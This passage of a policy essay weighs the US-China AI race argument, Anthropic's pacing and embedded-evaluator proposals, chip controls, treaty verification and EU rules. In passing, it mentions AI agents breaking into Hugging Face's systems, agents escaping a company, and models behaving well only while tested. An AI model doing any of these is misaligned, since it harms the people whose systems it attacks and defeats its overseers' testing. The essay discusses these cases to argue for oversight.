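The suspicion of a commercial motive rests on more than these remarks. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that the company can't afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Amodei as sincere but says his proposals "all benefit Anthropic", and adds that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' public statements amounted to an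 illegal agreement to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Such an agreement could harm customers even if every executive involved was sincere.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for others, according to 第一财经's *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* (2026), a Chinese business news report. This is a good answer for small start-ups. It is a weaker one for a company just behind Anthropic, which might be large enough to face the rules but have less money to comply with them.

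Amodei's September proposal does fairly well on the tests. He wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over China (quoted in Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*), so a larger lead would permit a longer slowdown. He also committed Anthropic, without waiting for other companies to agree, to giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Karpf doubts that this will restrain Anthropic much, because evaluators who depend on AI companies for money or future jobs may be reluctant to criticise them.

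Anthropic's support for chip controls is weak evidence of sacrifice, because those controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Its refusal to sell to companies based in China is better evidence, because it means giving up revenue. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also cited the delay of Mythos and the company's strict filters on biological questions. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, who had listed counterexamples, including $500 billion in compute deals and Anthropic's decision to drop its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei described the deals as ordinary business and defended the change in commitments as necessary flexibility.

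The strongest evidence for the critics came in October, when Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, which opponents of state AI rules also want. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

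The draft is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but slowing down would still be wise if AI agents were about to become as dangerous as Amodei fears. A government that accepted his warning could write the rules itself and decide whether they should favour any company.

### The Chinese accusation

Chinese commentators charge more broadly that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi interviewed, called the talk of slowing down a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. The timing of Anthropic's campaign gives this suspicion some support. The Decoder points out that the company published its *2028* paper, which urges Washington to close the loopholes in its chip controls, during Trump's visit to China in May 2026.

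The accusation is right about part of Amodei's plan, which openly aims to keep America ahead through chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. But the slowdown would restrain American companies while leaving Chinese ones free to catch up, so it would be a strange way to contain China. Beijing also has an interest in discrediting the export controls, and a newspaper it controls is weak evidence of what American executives believe. Another of Qi's interviewees, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down. That prediction is easier to test than a claim about motives, provided the companies let outsiders see how fast their internal research is moving.

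### Three statements scored

| | Trump, September 2026: don't slow down, because "whoever wins AI wins" | OpenAI, March 2025: loosen copyright limits or lose the race | Amodei, September 2026: slow down, but by no more than the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a policy and its effect on the lead | No | Names the policy, but exaggerates the effect | Yes, though the size of the lead is disputed |
| Supports measures that cost the speaker something | Mixed: briefly banned two American models, but eased chip sales | Little sign: chip controls also held back its competitors | Yes, in part |
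| Would change the conclusion if the lead changed | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes |
| Who gains, apart from the public | AI and chip companies | AI companies, at the expense of writers and publishers | Anthropic, if it helps to write the rules |

Trump's fear of losing to China may well be sincere. He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but gave no details and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Wanting to stay ahead of China isn't enough to decide which guardrails to reject. He would also need to know how much each one delayed American companies.

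Amodei scores better, but he also draws a conclusion that his fear doesn't support. He writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". Shultz objects that American companies are plainly not preventing them. Amodei himself says in the same essay that less severe incidents of the same kind as the attack on Hugging Face have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bauschard points out that Amodei also doesn't show how a marginal lead in models would become the military domination he fears. His record of turning away Chinese customers suggests that he believes the danger is real. But to conclude that America must never slow down by more than its lead, he would have to show that falling behind for a few months is worse than the accident that slowing down might have prevented.

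## What a weaker version of the argument justifies

A government can doubt that a lead of a few months would decide anything and still have good reasons to worry about Chinese AI. It could hold any of these claims, all of which assume less than the full race argument does:

| Claim | What it assumes | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fall far behind | A country with much weaker AI than its rival is easier to hack, threaten or outproduce | Chips, power, cyber defence and wider use of AI | Being first, or skipping tests to save a few weeks |
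| Do not stop alone and get nothing for it | The rival would carry on, and restraint is worth something in a bargain | Slowing down on stated conditions, and research on checking that a rival does the same | Going faster, or refusing every limit |
| Do not give a lead away | A lead has some value, even if it won't last | Guarding model weights, controlling chip exports and blocking distillation | Extending the lead at any price, or refusing to spend some of it on safety |

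A government could accept all of these weaker claims without believing that superintelligence is close or that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. But each contains a word that can be read broadly enough to bring back the full race argument. Unless "far" behind is defined by a figure on a stated measure, any gap will count. Getting "nothing" describes only a sacrifice that is worthless unless China makes it too. A test that keeps an American model from attacking American hospitals benefits America even if China never tests anything. And a company that uses two months of its lead to fix a dangerous model hasn't given those months away, as it would have if a spy had copied the model. Anthropic's *2028* describes America's task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage", which supports protecting a lead more than extending it.

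### Testing the measures

Guarding model weights has the fewest drawbacks. It preserves whatever lead a country has and keeps the model away from criminals who could remove its safeguards. The main objection is that tight security slows research, because engineers have to wait for permission to use their own models. A company slowed by 5% would fall about 18 days behind in a year, while a theft could erase its whole lead overnight. Companies would also need help from intelligence agencies, which would give the state some influence over them, so a law should specify what the agencies may see.

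Export controls protect a different part of the lead. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises both the controls and the belief, common in Washington, that whoever reaches AGI first wins. The case for the controls doesn't depend on that belief, because a large advantage in compute would also let America slow its research without falling behind. But someone who rejects the belief has to give more weight to the controls' drawbacks, including lost sales and China's greater determination to make its own chips. Controls on the best chips and chip-making tools are therefore easier to justify than controls on everything China might use.

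The wish not to fall far behind justifies cyber defence, much of which is useful against any attacker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Defenders need models about as good as the attackers' to find the same flaws. But a hospital that hasn't installed last year's security updates is no safer if America's lead grows from three months to six, and money for its technicians would help it more.

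Military defence is harder to separate from a race. Backup power stations and repaired software threaten nobody, but a fleet of drones that can defend Taiwan can also attack the mainland, and China may respond by building more of its own. A government that accepts only the weaker claims would still want some drones, but it would choose those least useful for a surprise attack, such as short-range interceptors.

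New power plants and data centres help a country avoid falling behind in AI research and use. But companies may use the extra compute to build more capable models faster, which is also acceleration. Parrack's cap on research compute would limit this, and he thinks America has enough compute to run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. A government could also attach conditions when it approves a site, such as strong security against theft. People living nearby may still object to higher electricity prices or to the loss of land and water, and fear of China is no basis for deciding who should bear these burdens.

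A government also needs its own staff to test models, because otherwise it has to take a company's word for how dangerous a model is and how far behind China is. CAISI and Britain's AISI already assess both. Companies pay far more than governments, ministers may press an agency to report good news, and a model may behave well only while it is being tested. These are reasons to give the testers independence and access to companies' training records. If governments relied on companies' own tests, models could still behave well only during testing, and the companies would have a conflict of interest.

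Research on verifying agreements costs less than the other measures, and a country can start it without anyone else's consent. Lifland and colleagues report that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Poor verification might create false confidence and hide another violation as large as the Soviet biological weapons programme. But without this research, a government won't know which promises are worth asking for.

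### The missing premise about testing

None of the weaker claims justifies an exemption from safety testing. A country that is three months ahead, and would consider itself far behind if it trailed by six, would have to lose nine months to its rival to fall that far behind. That would take about 19 two-week delays, all of which would have to slow research at home without slowing China. A company also keeps working while it tests a model, and the test doesn't help China unless someone leaks useful results.

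To justify the exemption, a politician must also argue that testing would use up more of the lead than the country can spare. That might be true of some rules. A regulator could take six months over a two-week test, or add new tests every year, and officials rarely give up powers once they have them. Defenders of the exemption are right to worry about this, but Congress could keep the test and cap the delay by letting a company go ahead if the regulator hasn't decided within 30 days.

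Testing can also protect a country's position. If its army or a power company depends on a model with a serious hidden fault, the country may be weaker than a rival whose model is slightly less capable but does what people expect.

### Restraint with conditions

A country that won't stop alone can still practice conditional restraint, which means slowing down for as long as certain conditions hold. The conditions may concern the size of its lead, its rival's conduct, or both.

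Mutual restraint on nuclear testing failed at first and later succeeded. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, because it had let its preparations lapse. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that America would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the three countries signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests, partly because other countries could detect fallout from an atmospheric test but could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

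Kennedy gave up little by making his promise, he could withdraw it, and Moscow could see whether he was keeping it. An AI company that slows down also gives up little and can reverse its decision, but outsiders can't observe its research to check that it has slowed. That is a serious weakness when each side must decide whether to trust the other. Conditions can also become excuses, because two governments that each promise to slow down as soon as the other does can wait indefinitely unless one of them takes a small first step.

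A slowdown that depends on the size of the lead needs a steady measure of it. Suppose Congress had suspended a slowdown whenever the lead, measured by Raschka's method, fell below 60 days. The lead was 52 days when Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. The slowdown would have stopped that day and resumed on October 31, simply because eight days had passed. An average over several months, calculated by a government agency from private tests, would avoid this and make it harder for companies to escape the limit by choosing a benchmark on which China looks close.

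### Amodei's plan and its sequel

Amodei's September proposal was a change of mind. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei had thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on without the democracies. Amodei also explained that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can study deception and cheating in existing models.

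His plan had these steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks already accept government supervisors who work inside them in a similar way.
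2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this might break competition law, so governments would have to help.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Embedded evaluators are the most useful part, because they could let other people confirm a slowdown that would otherwise be private. They would also give spies more people to try to bribe, though a small team adds little to the risk from thousands of employees. The evaluators can help only if they are allowed to publish what they find, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment suggest that companies might not let them publish everything.

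The Toda Peace Institute points out a gap in the second step: if the dangers are as large as Amodei says, governance must extend beyond a group of democracies. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification and a leading role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A process with that many members would probably move too slowly for someone who expects a crisis within a year. But a country outside the group would have no reason to follow rules it didn't help write, and AI agents that escape from a company can attack computers anywhere.

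Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, partly answers him by proposing a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing more generally. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

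Anthropic made further changes without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The longer wait could cost much more than the voluntary one. During the wait the company can keep using its old model for research, so it loses only the extra work that the new model would have done. If the new model doubles the pace of research, each day of waiting costs half a day. If it speeds up research by a quarter, each day costs a fifth of a day. These losses add up with every new model:

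| Each new model speeds up research by | Time lost after four models, 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |
| 100% | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |

A 14-day wait would use up little of a three-month lead. A 90-day wait could use up all of it if each model is a large improvement, unless Chinese companies also slowed because they had less to copy. Large improvements are also when a wait would matter most for safety, because the models would be changing fastest. Amodei says America should slow down by no more than its lead, so his longer limit fits that rule only if someone keeps measuring the lead or China accepts a similar limit.

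Puel called Anthropic's September commitments modest, and investors seem to have thought the November ones were modest too. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but shareholders would probably have sold if they had expected the company to fall behind.

### Offering China something in return

Amodei wants America to seek China's cooperation on safety without relaxing export controls. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think America should be ready to threaten to throttle China's access to technology, and to give up throttling in exchange for an agreement that slows AI development in both countries.

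The threat would be credible, because America gains from restricting China's chips even if no agreement follows. But a threat changes the other side's behaviour only if complying would end the harm. In 2026 Washington tightened its chip controls without offering to loosen them in return for slower AI development, so a Chinese official who favoured slowing down could not have promised colleagues that it would bring China more chips.

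America would also have to threaten to withhold something China wants. Bessent says China is ordering few H200s, so withholding them would achieve little. Rented compute abroad and chip-making tools probably matter more to China. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which many industries need. A threat that sets off another trade war might leave both governments less willing to discuss safety.

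If the threat worked, America would have to decide when to deliver the chips. China could break a promise to go slowly within weeks, but it would keep any chips it had already bought. America could reduce that risk by allowing sales in quarterly instalments and stopping them if inspectors found a violation or couldn't get in. Beijing might accept this, since it often works this way itself. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step", according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

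Under the proposal, Americans would give up the hope of staying ahead for ever. That would be hard to accept for someone who believes that AI will give one country a decisive advantage, but a government that only wants to avoid falling far behind could accept it, provided it could check that China was keeping to the deal.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24, 2026. Their governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications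 between their armed forces.

If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might think the American government had attacked them. A prompt warning through the channel could prevent retaliation. But Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't define an incident, so each government may decide for itself what it has to report.

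Neither government promised to slow down, limit the size of its models or admit inspectors. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials had kept chip export controls out of the preparatory talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

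By November the plans had grown a little. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could help both countries without slowing either much. A week later the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

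Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve people in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. The second description might let an AI system choose targets within an operation that a general had approved. The agreement extends the one Xi and Biden reached on nuclear weapons in 2024, but how far depends on wording that Bessent didn't give.

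The new American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's official account of the talks didn't mention chip controls. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They have shown that the two countries can discuss AI safety while competing, which weakens the claim that no agreement with China is possible. They haven't yet tested whether China would accept a limit on its own development, because America hasn't offered one.

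### What each side could check

Some promises about AI would be much easier to verify than others:

| Promise | What the other country could check | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limit total compute | Large data centres from satellites, and chip numbers by inspection | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| Limit the size of training runs | Activity at declared data centres, using inspectors or monitoring equipment | Training at undeclared sites |
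| Wait before using a new model for research | Company records, if evaluators work inside | Work that staff conceal from the evaluators |
| Report serious incidents | Attacks that reach its own computers | Accidents that stay inside a company |
| Keep people in military decisions | Very little | Whether an officer decided or just pressed a button |
| Stop looking for better algorithms | Very little | Almost all of it |

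Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement based on the more visible activities. A coalition led by America and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to their plan because neither country would trust the other. Limits on training are easier to enforce than the ban on research, which a few people could break in an office. They would restrict both because better algorithms would let a country do more with the same chips.

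Inspectors can verify an agreement without seeing everything. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to each other's nuclear sites. They counted the warheads on a missile through covers that hid their design. AI inspectors might confirm how heavily a set of chips was being used without copying the model on them, but engineers haven't yet built a system for this that both governments would trust.

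Large violations are also easier to catch. If a country declared 200 data centres and inspectors visited 18 chosen at random each year, they would have a 9% chance of visiting any particular site. But if the country were cheating at 20 of them, inspectors would have an 86% chance of visiting at least one of those 20. So a treaty could probably stop a secret project that needed a large share of the country's declared compute. It would offer much less protection if researchers found a way to build dangerous models with a few thousand chips, which becomes more likely as algorithms improve.

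### Countries without a frontier lead

Britain, Canada and most EU countries have no frontier lead to lose, so the weaker claims support different aims there.

One policy the weaker argument justifies is promoting AI adoption. A country that buys its models from abroad can still fall behind if its firms, hospitals and armed forces don't learn to use them. It can train workers and clean up public data without weakening any check on the models.

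Governments that depend on foreign AI models also risk losing access to them. When the Trump administration briefly banned two of Anthropic's models, a foreign ministry that depended on them would have had no say. Governments can reduce this risk by signing contracts with several suppliers and keeping an older system ready. Canada has set aside C$2 billion for domestic compute, and the EU plans several sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A site with 100,000 H100s would have less than a tenth of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Such a site would be too small to win a frontier race, but it could keep essential public services running.

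Complete independence would cost far more than most of these countries could pay, and they would still need American chips. Open-weight models are a cheaper way to depend less on American companies, because nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded. But the best open model is Chinese. A European government that used it would have to check it for hidden faults and political censorship, and might have to rely on a Chinese company for the next version.

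Allies can gain bargaining power from things America needs. The Netherlands has ASML, and the EU has a market of about 450 million people. Britain has skilled testers at AISI, who examined Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. These allies can ask for early access to models, incident reports or a part in writing safety standards. They would lose some of this influence if they abandoned their own rules and testing.

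Amodei's earlier proposals offered allies a place in a democratic coalition that would use supply chains and export controls to keep autocracies out. The Decoder called this Cold War logic. Joining might give allies better access, but they would also bear some of the costs of the controls, as ASML does when it can't sell its best machines to China. They should ask for a say in decisions about pacing before they join.

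### Europe's delay and the Paris Call

The EU has delayed part of its AI Act in the name of competitiveness. These rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, and most were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

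Europe has no frontier lead for the delay to protect. The delay also leaves in place the Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable models, who have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. If Europe's aim is adoption, relaxing rules on everyday use makes more sense than relaxing rules on the most dangerous models.

It is less clear that the delay will do much for adoption. The Commission had a good reason for it, because the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply weren't ready. But it estimated that its wider package of simpler digital rules would save only up to €5 billion by 2029, about 0.03% of the EU's annual output. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones. Both countries had the same AI Act, and its high-risk duties hadn't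 begun in either, so skills, money and the kinds of business in each country must explain most of the difference.

The delay also helps American and Chinese suppliers as much as European ones, because the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU. It may therefore increase both Europe's use of AI and its dependence on foreign suppliers. Job applicants rejected by faulty programs also wait longer for protection. A short delay to finish the standards is easy to defend, but fear of China adds little to the case for it.

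Some allies have also tried to shape safety rules directly. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

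Shared alerts would be useful to countries like Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach about three months late, and the signatories gave up very little speed by agreeing to them. But a company can still decide that testing isn't appropriate, and the call has no penalty for a company that stays silent. Governments could strengthen the promises without American or Chinese consent by refusing to buy AI for public services from any company that won't report incidents within a few days. A company might reject that condition from a single small country, which would then lose access to a good model, but it would find a group of countries harder to refuse.
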